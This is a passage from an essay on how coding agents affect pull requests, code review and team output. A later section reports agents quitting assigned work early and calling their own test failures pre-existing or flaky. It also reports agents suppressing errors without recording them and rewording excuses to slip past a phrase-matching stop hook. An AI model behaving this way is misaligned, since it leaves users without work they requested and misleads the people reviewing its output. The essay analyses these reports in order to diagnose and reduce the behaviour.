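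This method works only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots take, which plausibly has little to do with a firm's growth. But a firm may also change its review rules when it adopts agents, and the method would then count the effect of the new rules as an effect of the agents.

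| Outcome | Change after firms adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Jira issues resolved | Small rise, not significant |
| Review time per pull request | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests with changes requested | From 13% to about 25% |
| Size of pull requests | No significant change |

The last four rows come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper. Chen and Stratton's abstract confirms the direction of the changes in review time, comments and revisions. The flat pull request size also fits their totals, since 30% more lines across 23% more pull requests is about 6% more lines per pull request.

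The extra code didn't lead to a clear increase in finished work. A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were finishing the same number of issues, but larger ones. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

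So reviewers were taking longer over pull requests of about the same size. For every 100 pull requests a firm used to open, reviewers sent back 13. With agents, the firm would open 123, and reviewers would send back about 31. This suggests that the number and quality of pull requests slowed review more than their size did. Smaller ones might still help, because a reviewer may find 100 lines from an agent harder to judge than 100 lines from a colleague who can explain them, and so want agents' changes in smaller portions.

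Stricter rules could also explain part of the result. According to Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a new rule, introduced after outages caused by AI-generated code, that a senior engineer must approve such code. Only one person on that engineer's project could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior's work about once a week. Shorter diffs or better code would do little to reduce that wait.

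AI reviewers may account for many of the additional comments. Nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, and the tools generated 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% increase includes AI comments, and the 23.3% share is typical of firms with agents, people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request than before.

Jellyfish offered several explanations for the flat output when it presented an earlier version of the study. Coding may never have been what limited these firms' output, or developers may have spent the time they saved on tests and old problems in the code. Firms may also have used AI mainly for low-risk maintenance, or adopted it too recently for results to show.

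*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar drop in gains between writing code and releasing it. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, the paper estimates that AI tools raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the new version covers 655 firms and includes data through August 2026. The new estimates may therefore differ from those in the table.

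### Are pull requests getting larger?

Other company data do show larger pull requests. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request at one group of companies grew 64%, from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. That is still less than the 100 lines described as reasonable in Google's guide. Jellyfish says AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average.

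These figures conflict less with Chen and Stratton's than they seem to. DX followed the same companies for a year but didn't compare them with companies that had no agents, so other changes that year could have contributed to its results. And a finding of no significant change doesn't rule out a moderate increase.

The effect of a pull request's size is also hard to separate from the effects of the agent and the task. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Claude Code's pull requests waited longer for their first review, but they were about eight times the median size of the other groups. The researchers compared pull requests of similar size, but this only partly solved the problem because they didn't know what kinds of task each agent had received.

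*We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* argues that heavy use of AI pushes teams past the limit recommended by a SmartBear and Cisco study it cites, which is fewer than 200 lines per pull request. Reviewers in the study found fewer defects per line in longer changes, but those changes may also contain more routine code with fewer defects to find.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in AIDev before and after agents arrived in their repositories. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no visible agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends. Some of those 228 may have used agents that left no trace, which would make the comparison understate any effect of agents.

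Reviews became faster for these developers but slower at Chen and Stratton's firms. The setting may explain the difference, since a company can require a senior engineer's approval while many GitHub projects let an author merge alone. Estimates made without a comparison group can be enormous. *Agentic Code Review*, an essay on Addy Osmani's website, cites a report in which median review duration rose by 441.5% and the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. The essay warns that the companies that produce such figures sell products for this market.

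DORA, a research team at Google that surveys software workers, has long recommended small batches. Its 2025 report lists them among seven practices that it associates with greater benefits from AI. This is a correlation across teams, and teams that work in small batches may also have better tests and faster releases. Scientific American reports that DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people, of whom 90% used AI at work and more than 80% said it had made them more productive. Such answers can be badly wrong. In a METR trial described in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools*, developers using AI thought they were 20% faster but took 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

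### Splitting one change into a stack

A team that wants smaller pull requests can have the agent split a large change into a stack of them. GitHub now supports stacked pull requests directly, which developers had wanted for years.

Suppose the developer of the billing program asks an agent to let each customer choose how dates appear on invoices. The agent produces a working branch with 700 changed lines. It contains a database migration (a script that changes the structure of the database), changes to the API that other programs use to access the billing system, and a new menu on the settings page. The API needs a column that the migration creates, and the menu calls the API, so the migration has to come first, then the API changes, then the menu.

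| Pull request, from the bottom up | Changed lines | What must be true if the team merges nothing above it |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | 60 | Existing code works with the new column, and every invoice looks the same as before |
| API | 260 | Programs that don't specify a date format get the same dates as before |
| Settings menu | 380 | Customers can choose a format, and their invoices use it |

The developer and the agent could then proceed as follows.

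1. The agent writes a plan that lists the parts, the files in each and what each part needs from the others. The developer reads it before the agent moves any code. This is a cheap moment to notice that the agent also redesigned the invoice template, which nobody requested.
2. The agent creates a branch for the migration, starting from the main branch. It starts the API branch from the migration branch, and the menu branch from the API branch.
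3. The agent makes each branch pass its tests without the branches above it. This can require new code. In the original branch, every customer record might have received a format through the new API. The migration now has to supply a default, because it may run a week before the API exists. Tests have to move too, and one that picks a format from the menu can run only at the top of the stack.
4. The agent opens a pull request for each branch, and the API reviewer sees 260 lines rather than 320.
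5. Reviewers start with the migration. They can skim the other two to see where the work is going, but close reading is better left until the parts below have settled.
6. When a reviewer asks for a correction, the agent makes it in the branch where it belongs and carries it upwards. If the migration accepts any text as a date format and the reviewer wants only three permitted values, the API must reject other values and the menu must offer those three. The agent rebases the upper branches, which means replaying their commits on top of the corrected code, and reruns the tests on all three.
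7. The team merges the migration, then the API, then the menu.

Before the last merge, the developer can compare the top of the stack with the original 700-line branch. The two should match apart from corrections and compatibility code, so any other difference is something the agent lost or added while splitting the branch.

Carrying corrections upwards used to be the tedious part of stacking, and an agent does it quickly. People still have to reread the affected changes, though. For example, anyone who had already approved the API change when the list of formats changed has to look at it again.

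The team has to undo the work in the opposite order. If they remove the new column while the API still uses it, invoices may fail. Removing the column also deletes any choices customers already saved, and reverting the code won't bring those back.

### The cost of a tall stack

Sweers (2026) wrote *Stop Sending Tall PR Stacks* as a reviewer worn out by too many tall stacks of pull requests. Sweers uses stacks for some work but doesn't believe that anyone has 15 changes that must merge one after another. A stack that tall brings 15 times the overhead, automated checks and reviews. Sweers thinks stacks should be the exception and contain at most about five pull requests, even for a substantial change.

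Each part is shorter, so fifteen times as many reviews doesn't mean fifteen times as much reading. The estimate for automated checks may even be too low, for example if every part needs one correction, the team merges each part before correcting the next, and each correction reruns the checks on every remaining part.

| Number of parts | Initial runs | Runs after corrections | Total runs | Total for one pull request with as many corrections |
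|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| 15 | 15 | 120 | 135 | 16 |

With *n* parts, the total is *n* + *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of *n*. Real stacks may need fewer corrections, and a project can skip some checks on the upper parts, but a limit of about five parts still looks sensible when checks are slow.

Sweers's alternative is a single pull request made of small, logical commits, which the reviewer reads one at a time. The date-format change would have a migration commit, an API commit and a menu commit, so the reviewer would get the same three portions, with one discussion and one approval at the end. An agent can follow this instruction as easily as one about stacks. But GitHub directs reviewers to a page that shows all the changed files in alphabetical order, which mixes the three parts together again.

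The parts of a single pull request also have to merge together, whereas with a stack, the migration can merge while people are still arguing about the menu. If the team combines each pull request into one commit when merging, as Cherny does, the three commits also become one, and someone tracing a bug can narrow it down only to the whole 700-line change.

Splitting can also make a complicated change look simpler than it is. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* advises reviewers to spend the first minute or two on the list of files and the size of the diff, decide whether the task is narrow or complex, and review it accordingly. A reviewer following that advice would probably give a 60-line migration a light review. Yet the permitted date formats affect the API and the menu, and a mistake in them is harder to correct once customers' choices are in the database.

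### A 13,758-line pull request, redone in parts

In *The “One More Prompt” risk of agentic coding*, Van der Lee describes building an editor for recordings in RocketSim, a tool for app developers. Van der Lee had planned the feature and divided the work into branches, but merged them into one big feature branch without reviewing them carefully. Each time the work seemed nearly done, another bug turned up that an agent could fix during lunch. The final pull request added 13,758 lines and removed 1,057. The later prompts broke more than they fixed, and parts of the editor that had worked well became slow.

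Van der Lee started again and used the old branch as a reference. Every new agent received a prompt to compare that branch with the main one, find "the smallest next change we can copy over", and simplify the code rather than copy it blindly. Van der Lee chose among the suggested changes, read every file and merged each pull request before starting the next. Some pull requests only made existing code accessible to other parts of the program and took very little time to review.

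Other pull requests still changed more than 20 files and several hundred lines, but van der Lee found them much easier to review than the original because each had a single purpose. Splitting the original into 100-line pull requests would have produced about 138 of them.

This approach avoids most of the drawbacks of a stack. Only one part is open at a time, so no later parts need updating when it changes. It suits van der Lee, an independent developer who can approve a pull request as soon as it is ready. In a team where each review takes a day, 30 parts in sequence would take 30 working days, while a stack would let the agent keep working during reviews.

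The report can't isolate the effect of splitting the work, because other things changed too. Van der Lee reviewed much more strictly the second time and already knew how the finished editor should work. The first attempt served as a very large prototype, which would have been a wasteful way to plan before agents made code so easy to write.

Van der Lee now opens a new pull request for any bug that existed before the task and for anything that doesn't need fixing yet. A new agent gets the extra prompt, so the current task can end. In the date-parser example, the copied helper and the invoice test would both go into separate pull requests.

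*Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes dividing large features into pieces for coding agents before any code is written. Cate's agents produce about 50 pull requests a day. Before the split, each large feature gets a written specification for a person to review, a separate Claude conversation that acts as its product owner, and a feature flag. Cate reports faster progress on large features with no slowdown in small fixes. But Cate had also started pushing stalled, nearly finished work through to completion, so dividing the features may explain only part of the improvement.

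### Comparing small and large pull requests in one company

Jellyfish's published figures on its own developers show how hard it is to isolate the effect of size. From January to March 2026, the company compared 18 developers who used Bugbot, an AI reviewer, with 54 who didn't.

| | Bugbot users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Average size in lines | 268 | 1,481 |
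| Share with changes requested | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Time to first review, including by bots | 0.2 hours | 0.6 hours |

The others' pull requests were more than five times as long, yet reviewers asked for changes almost equally often. That could mean size made little difference to quality, or that reviewers gave up reading 1,481 lines closely. The faster first review proves little because Bugbot's own review counts as one. Jellyfish acknowledges that the two groups may already have been different. Bugbot users also submitted far less code, about 10,000 lines each against 27,000 (multiplying the first two rows), so they weren't simply cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

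No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned agents to split their work or leave it whole and then measured the effect on review. Such an experiment would need to count the total time people spend on all the parts, including anything they reread after a correction to a pull request lower in the stack. Measuring each pull request separately would make splitting look good even if the total time went up.

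### Too many pull requests at Apache DataFusion

Anyone can open a pull request in an open-source project, so maintainers can't control how many arrive. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

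One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb believes most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to agents, with little or no human review before submission. Lamb used to feel that anyone who had taken the trouble to learn the project and write a change was owed a careful reply. That stopped making sense when pull requests took much less effort to create than to review.

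Even a four-line fix needs somebody to check that the problem is real and that the fix is in the right place, so small diffs wouldn't have solved this. Lamb often sees AI-generated code that works but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom, though people's pull requests have these faults too.

The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts, so they have to choose which changes matter most to them. The three-part date-format stack would just fit within the limit, but a stack with more than three parts would have to keep its upper parts as drafts. The maintainers also turn away agents that work without meaningful human oversight, and they close pull requests sooner when questions go unanswered or the replies are plainly unedited agent output.

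Automated checks had also become a bottleneck. On some days in the fall, they took more than seven hours to start. The project moved each contributor's checks to that contributor's own copy of the repository, where the checks use the contributor's allowance of computing time, and the wait fell to minutes. The number of open pull requests was still rising in December, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change.

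Lamb also asks for changes much more often, sometimes after another maintainer has approved the code. In one case, the author had to read the code comments and restate them in their own words, and the diff shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Revisions cut another pull request from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 and made the change in behaviour easy to see in the tests. Size did matter in that case, but the author reduced the total amount to read, which splitting doesn't do.

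The project also received a series of small patches from different authors to the code that plans subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for a new query and introduced bugs that produced wrong results. An author told to fix only the reported query would have written much the same patch. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design, which will probably need a larger change than any of the patches.

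## Reports of agents leaving work for later

Each person who sent DataFusion a patch for one kind of query left the general problem to somebody else. Engineers routinely do this, and the advice to keep changes small depends on it. But an agent may also label part of its assigned task as future work and stop, which users of coding agents often complain about.

### Justified deferral and unfinished work

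Deferral is justified if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone can do the remaining work separately.
2. There is a record of it where the people responsible will see it.
3. The user has agreed to leave it out, or would agree if asked.
4. The merged part is safe even if nobody ever does the rest.

On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one developer described an agent's proposal that fails most of these. The developer had asked the agent to add a language setting to a widely used function and to pass a default value everywhere the program called it. The agent found 67 calls, described this as a substantial change, and suggested committing only the new function signature, with a TODO comment (a note in the code about unfinished work) for the calls. The comment would have left some record of the remaining work, but the developer had explicitly asked for the calls to change, and the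 program wouldn't compile until they did.

Most cases are less clear.

| Work left for later | Can someone do it separately? | Where is the record? | Would the user agree? | Is the merged part safe without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging the two date helpers | Yes | Issue tracker | Probably | Yes, if the copy works |
| Repairing an invoice test that already failed | Yes | The agent's closing summary | Probably | As safe as before |
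| The menu for choosing a date format | Yes | Open pull request | Yes | Yes, invoices look the same |
| Making the leap-year fix reject 29 February 2100 | Yes, but it belongs to the fix | TODO comment | Probably not | No, the parser accepts a date that doesn't exist |
| Finding the cause of an error that the agent has only suppressed | Yes | Nowhere | Not if they knew | No, the fault continues unseen |

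The developer yunjeongiya, who runs 16 Claude Code sessions in parallel, had an experience similar to the last row. One session proposed catching an error for now, because the matter was urgent, and looking for the cause later.

The fourth condition gives the most protection because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. A user who understands the risk may still choose to release a partial fix, for instance to stop a crash an hour before a deadline, but an agent shouldn't make that choice alone. In all these cases the agent knows that something is missing, which wasn't true of most of the corrective fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted.

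### Claude Code issue 42796

Complaints about unfinished work became prominent in spring 2026. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD filed issue 42796 in Claude Code's GitHub repository on 2 April. The issue's title described the tool as "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The analysis behind it was benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from benvanik's logs of 6,852 sessions, mostly of systems programming.

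benvanik wrote a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent is about to finish its turn, to keep the agent from ending its work early. The script searches the agent's last message for about 50 phrases. If it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts the agent to continue. It blocked 173 stops in 17 days, starting on 8 March.

| What the phrases suggested | Times | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The problem wasn't the agent's doing | 73 | "existing issue" |
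| The agent wanted permission to continue | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| This was a good moment to stop | 18 | "natural checkpoint" |
| The fault was a known limitation or future work | 14 | "future work" |
| The session had become too long | 4 | "getting long" |

These categories add up to 149, but the daily counts in the same document add up to 176, so the total is approximate. The split between categories is also rough, because the script stops at the first phrase it finds and checks for disowning phrases first. A message that disowned a failure and also asked to continue was counted only as disowning.

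The script is also triggered by accurate statements, not only excuses. "I fixed an existing bug" would trigger it, and so would a closing summary that listed a pre-existing bug as a follow-up, as Anthropic's sample instruction for Fable 5.1 requests. In benvanik's projects, every test was supposed to pass before the agent started, and the script sends the agent a message that any failure must therefore be its own. If the tests did all pass beforehand, "existing issue" was usually a false excuse. In the date-parser example, it would be an accurate description of the invoice test.

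The document gives a count of zero before 8 March, but the behaviour wasn't new. Another row in the analysis lists six earlier occasions when benvanik had to correct the agent for disowning a problem, and 13 later ones, so it may have become more common. It isn't clear whether anyone searched the older logs for the phrases being counted, each of which benvanik had added after a particular incident, or whether the script didn't exist yet.

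Benvanik was also running many more agents in March. The logs contain 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March. The February figure must be incomplete, because benvanik typed 5,608 prompts that month and each prompt needs at least one request. The true increase was therefore smaller than the eightyfold increase in the logs, but probably still large enough to produce many more stops.

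Measures that adjust for the amount of use are more informative. Benvanik interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls (commands, edits and similar actions) up to 12 February, and 5.9 times between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits made to files the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Something had clearly changed, but it could have been the agent, the tasks or the number of sessions one person was trying to supervise.

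The count is good evidence that one heavy user had to tell an agent to keep going about ten times a day. To turn it into a rate, benvanik would need to know how many messages the script checked and have a person judge a sample of the matches. The rate would still describe only one person's projects.

### Possible causes

The analysis attributes the behavior to reduced thinking. It estimates that the median length of the model's reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month. Claude wrote that it couldn't tell from the inside how deeply it was thinking, so its explanation has no special authority.

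Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and copied the reply to Hacker News. He said that one change the analysis blamed only hid the reasoning from users and didn't reduce it. Two other changes could have reduced it. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 had begun setting its own thinking time, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. Users could reverse both. Shortly before Cherny posted on Hacker News, the analysis's author had said in the same thread that the problems persisted at maximum effort with the February change turned off. Another user there reported that nearly the same settings restored the old performance.

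On 23 April, Anthropic published its own findings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | During the phrase count, 8–25 March? |
|---|---|---|
| Medium default effort instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Yes |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No |
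| An instruction to keep messages very short | 16 to 20 April | No |

Only the lower effort setting overlaps with the 173 stops, and it wouldn't have affected anyone who had already chosen maximum effort. It also came too late to explain why the agent was reading fewer files before each edit by mid-February. The first of Cherny's two changes fits that timing better, but Anthropic didn't list it as a fault in its later account. Anthropic also didn't mention agents disowning failures or stopping early.

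Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems in the harness rather than in the models. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's account, but it doesn't cover complaints about other companies' tools, because the three changes affected Claude Code and two related Anthropic products. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, Peter_Jaeger complained that agents in Cursor mostly did only 20% of what they were told, and a commenter on Hacker News had noticed Opus 4.6 taking poor shortcuts in Copilot.

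Some heavy users saw no problem. One was building business software from written specifications, and another's team broke work into small steps that a person reviewed. A third commenter suspected that the code itself was the cause. Benvanik had merged 191,000 lines in one weekend, and if that left the projects in a poor state, the agent may have had no clean way to finish its tasks. Nobody has tested this explanation or the others. Running the same tasks at both effort levels, with the same model and code, would have been a good start.

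### Tests that were supposedly already failing

In the thread about the issue, several developers said they had also seen agents dismiss failures as old. One said the agent ignored a failing test unless it was obviously related to the latest edit. Another had seen the agent call failures old when its own code had caused them, and a third had seen it do so with tests it had just written. Someone else pointed out that human colleagues do the same.

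A developer in the other Hacker News discussion runs agents against tests the agents can't see. The agents' most common excuses were that a test had already been failing or that it was flaky, meaning it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. The developer saw this habit in both open and closed models. A commenter in the first thread said Codex didn't have it.

An agent can check the first excuse by running the test on the code as it was before the change. Checking for flakiness takes more runs. A test that fails at random 30% of the time will still pass three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so three passes on the old code don't show that the new code is at fault. It would pass ten times in a row only about 3% of the time.

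One commenter instead added a line to CLAUDE.md telling the agent to fix every failing test, including old failures. That avoids arguments about whether a failure is old, but it also removes the limit on scope, because the agent would have to repair the invoice test in the parser's pull request. Asking the agent to report the test's result on the old code keeps the diff small and gives the reviewer a result to check.

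### Scope discipline as tunnel vision

A limit on scope can encourage agents to leave work undone. *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, a post on Cursor's forum, lists 14 recurring faults in work by Composer 2.5, a coding model. In the last, the agent avoids edits outside its task but also stops thinking about what lies outside it, such as the code that uses its output. The post recommends separating what the agent may change from what it must consider.

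While the date parser rejects 29 February, no such date can reach the reports. Once an agent fixes the parser, the date enters the system, and the next monthly report fails if the copied helper has the same bug. The four-line fix is therefore unsafe to merge alone, although it looked safe. An agent that read the reporting code without editing it could warn the developer, who might then widen the task or delay the merge.

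The same post describes agents that labelled missing tests or database migrations as outside blockers or future work, although nothing prevented them from doing the work. Other agents narrowed the definition of "done" after a check failed. Under the post's rule, agents may defer work only where the person in charge has explicitly allowed it. This is stricter than asking whether the user would agree, and safer for anything that is hard to undo.

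The post contains no counts, prompts or code examples, so readers can't tell how often any of this happened. The work also involved a separate "architect", and a narrow handoff from the architect could produce tunnel vision as easily as the model could.

Some users respond by almost never letting agents leave work for later. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion*, an anonymous guide, lets an agent defer a bug for only five reasons: missing data, a missing tool or library, an unsettled design decision, code in a repository it can't reach, or a fix that touches more than ten files or two systems. The agent must fix every other bug in the same session. In the date parser case, this would produce the nine-file pull request, because nine files is under the limit. The guide also requires the agent to write down every deferred bug with a reason, which is more useful and works just as well with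 a narrower scope.

The guide also warns that agents reword banned excuses, so that "pre-existing" becomes "a separate refactor". It offers no data on this, but a list of phrases can't cover every wording. A check on the work itself is harder to get past by rewording an excuse. Anthropic describes two ways to set up such a check in Claude Code. A stop hook can run a check each time the agent tries to finish, or the user can set a goal that a separate evaluator examines after every turn. Neither detects missing work that the check doesn't cover.

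### When an agent should ask

A small benchmark of "ticket discipline" tested whether agents ask when a request leaves an important decision open. The request was to add an "expedite" priority to a program with two queues, one for returns and one for the warehouse. Both queues used the same function to interpret priorities. One version of the ticket limited the new priority to returns, a second approved it everywhere, and a third left its scope open.

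When the ticket stated the boundary, agents followed it in all 12 runs of the first round and in six later runs. When the boundary was undefined, agents asked a question and stopped in five of nine runs. In the other four, which all passed every test, they changed the code without asking, twice for returns only and twice for both queues.

The tests couldn't have caught a wrong choice, because they only checked that existing priorities still worked. Writing a test for the new priority would have required the decision that the ticket left out. Changing only the returns queue wasn't necessarily safer, because if the company wanted the new priority everywhere, the job would have been half done and the two queues inconsistent.

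The result is more useful as an example than as a measurement. It covers one invented task, with three "runs" (a term left undefined) for each of three agent setups. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 asked every time and two Codex setups asked once each, but the Claude Code and Codex setups differed in both model and harness, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The benchmark's designer had also already decided that asking was right, and had told the agents to ask if ambiguity prevented a defensible implementation. A team might prefer an agent that picks one option and clearly reports its choice.

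Whether an agent should ask or guess depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. If a question takes five minutes of the user's time and undoing a wrong guess takes 30, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above one in six. That threshold is lower if the mistake would affect customers' data, and higher if the user is asleep and the agent would sit idle until morning.

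Most of the permission-seeking that annoyed benvanik clearly fails this test. When the user has asked for the whole task, "Should I continue?" has only one sensible answer. An agent would have better reason to ask whether the new priority should apply to the warehouse, since yes and no are both sensible answers and nothing in the repository shows which is right.

The Cursor post suggests that, after asking a question, an agent can continue with whatever is safe under every interpretation. An agent that is unsure whether the reports should accept 29 February can write the parser fix and its test while it waits, and leave the merge until it has an answer. Deferring is better than asking when the extra work is optional and separate, such as merging the helpers, because the agent can report it at the end without interrupting anyone.

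### How often people come back to deferred work

Human developers also leave work for later, and they sometimes mark it in code comments with words such as TODO or FIXME. Researchers call these known shortcuts or gaps self-admitted technical debt, and Yunjeongiya's post summarises several studies of it.

Potdar and Shihab (2014) found comments leaving work for later in 2.4% to 31% of files across four large projects. Experienced developers wrote more of them, and time pressure made no clear difference. This suggests that such comments are an ordinary part of engineering rather than a sign of haste.

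In five open-source Java projects, the median lifetime of the comments ranged from 18 to 172 days, and some comments lasted more than ten years. Between 20% and 50% of removals were accidental, because the surrounding code had disappeared. Developers mentioned the removal in only 8% of the commits that removed a comment.

Yunjeongiya treats the 8% as the share of debts that developers resolved on purpose. That is too pessimistic, since a developer can finish the work without mentioning the old comment in the commit message. If up to half of the removals were accidental, then at least half were deliberate. Developers do seem to return to much of the work they mark for later, though often months afterward. These percentages exclude comments that are still in the code.

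There is less evidence about agents. The post cites an analysis of about 300,000 commits by AI tools, in which 22.7% of the quality problems they introduced were still there at the last check. The analysis counted faults in the code, not work the tools had promised to return to, and the post reports no clean comparison with how often humans defer work. Nobody seems to have tracked how many of the follow-ups that agents promise are ever opened.

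### The need for a written record

A person who promises to rename a function next week may remember to do it, but a new agent session normally starts with only what its harness loads and what it finds in the repository. If the last session mentioned a copied helper function only in its chat, nothing prompts the next session to look for it. Some products save written notes between sessions, but another developer's agent may not see them.

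In March, a bug at Anthropic caused Claude to lose the record of its reasoning partway through a task. Claude kept editing and running commands with less and less memory of why it had chosen to, and users saw it repeat itself. Keeping the full history of a session prevents this while the session lasts, but a colleague who takes over the work a month later is unlikely to read that history.

The best place to record deferred work depends on who has to act on it. The whole team can see an issue in the tracker, and someone can assign it. A TODO comment reaches the next person to edit that file, if anyone does. Only the user sees the agent's closing summary, and they then have to move the item somewhere permanent. For a defect, the agent can add a test that demonstrates it and mark the failure as expected, so the next person doesn't have to rediscover the problem.

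The wording of a TODO comment also matters. Wang and others (2024), also cited by yunjeongiya, judged 46.7% of 2,863 TODO comments in popular Java projects to be of low quality, for instance because they were vague. "TODO: fix dates" helps neither a person nor an agent, whereas "The parser accepts 29 February 2100, which doesn't exist; apply the century rule and add a test" gives an agent in a new session enough information to begin.

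Yunjeongiya's own CLAUDE.md forbids the agent to put off tests, documentation or difficult cases, and tells it to ask the user if work really needs splitting. In another experiment described in the post, Gamage (2026) found that models' compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while they continued to carry out every required action. This is a reason to add a required action, such as "End with a list of everything requested that you haven't done", to a prohibition like "Don't defer work", which the agent might stop following in a long session. The user can also see at once if the list is missing. However, Gamage's paper is a single preprint, and in *Harness-IF* agents broke the two kinds of rule about equally often.

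### Whether agents learned this from people

Yunjeongiya suggests that agents learned from human text to put work off, since models train on code full of TODO comments and on discussions in which developers postpone things. This would fit Påhlsson-Notini's complaint that agents copy human failings. The explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because finding a pattern in the training data doesn't show that it caused the behaviour.

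The post offers two more explanations. People who rate a model's answers during training may prefer a confident, agreeable reply to an admission that the work is incomplete. They may also notice unrequested changes more easily than missing ones, which would make it safer for the model to do too little. Yunjeongiya found no study that directly measured either one's effect on deferral. The FixedBench results also complicate the second explanation, because agents often edited code that needed no change.

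Differences between models are evidence that agents don't get the habit of leaving work for later from human text alone. Competing companies presumably train on much of the same public code, yet users report the habit far more often in some models than in others. If benvanik's agent really did change within a few weeks while using the same model, training data can't explain that change either.

Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a small model on the same data, except that TODO comments and talk of later work would be removed for one copy. They would then give both copies tasks with a checklist of required parts and count the parts each left undone. They could also compare a model before and after the training stage in which people rate its answers, to see whether it starts leaving work for later only then. A third experiment could keep the training text the same and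 subtract points for every requested item the model leaves out. If deferral fell sharply, companies could reduce it without knowing where it came from, though they would also have to check that the model hadn't started fixing things nobody asked for.
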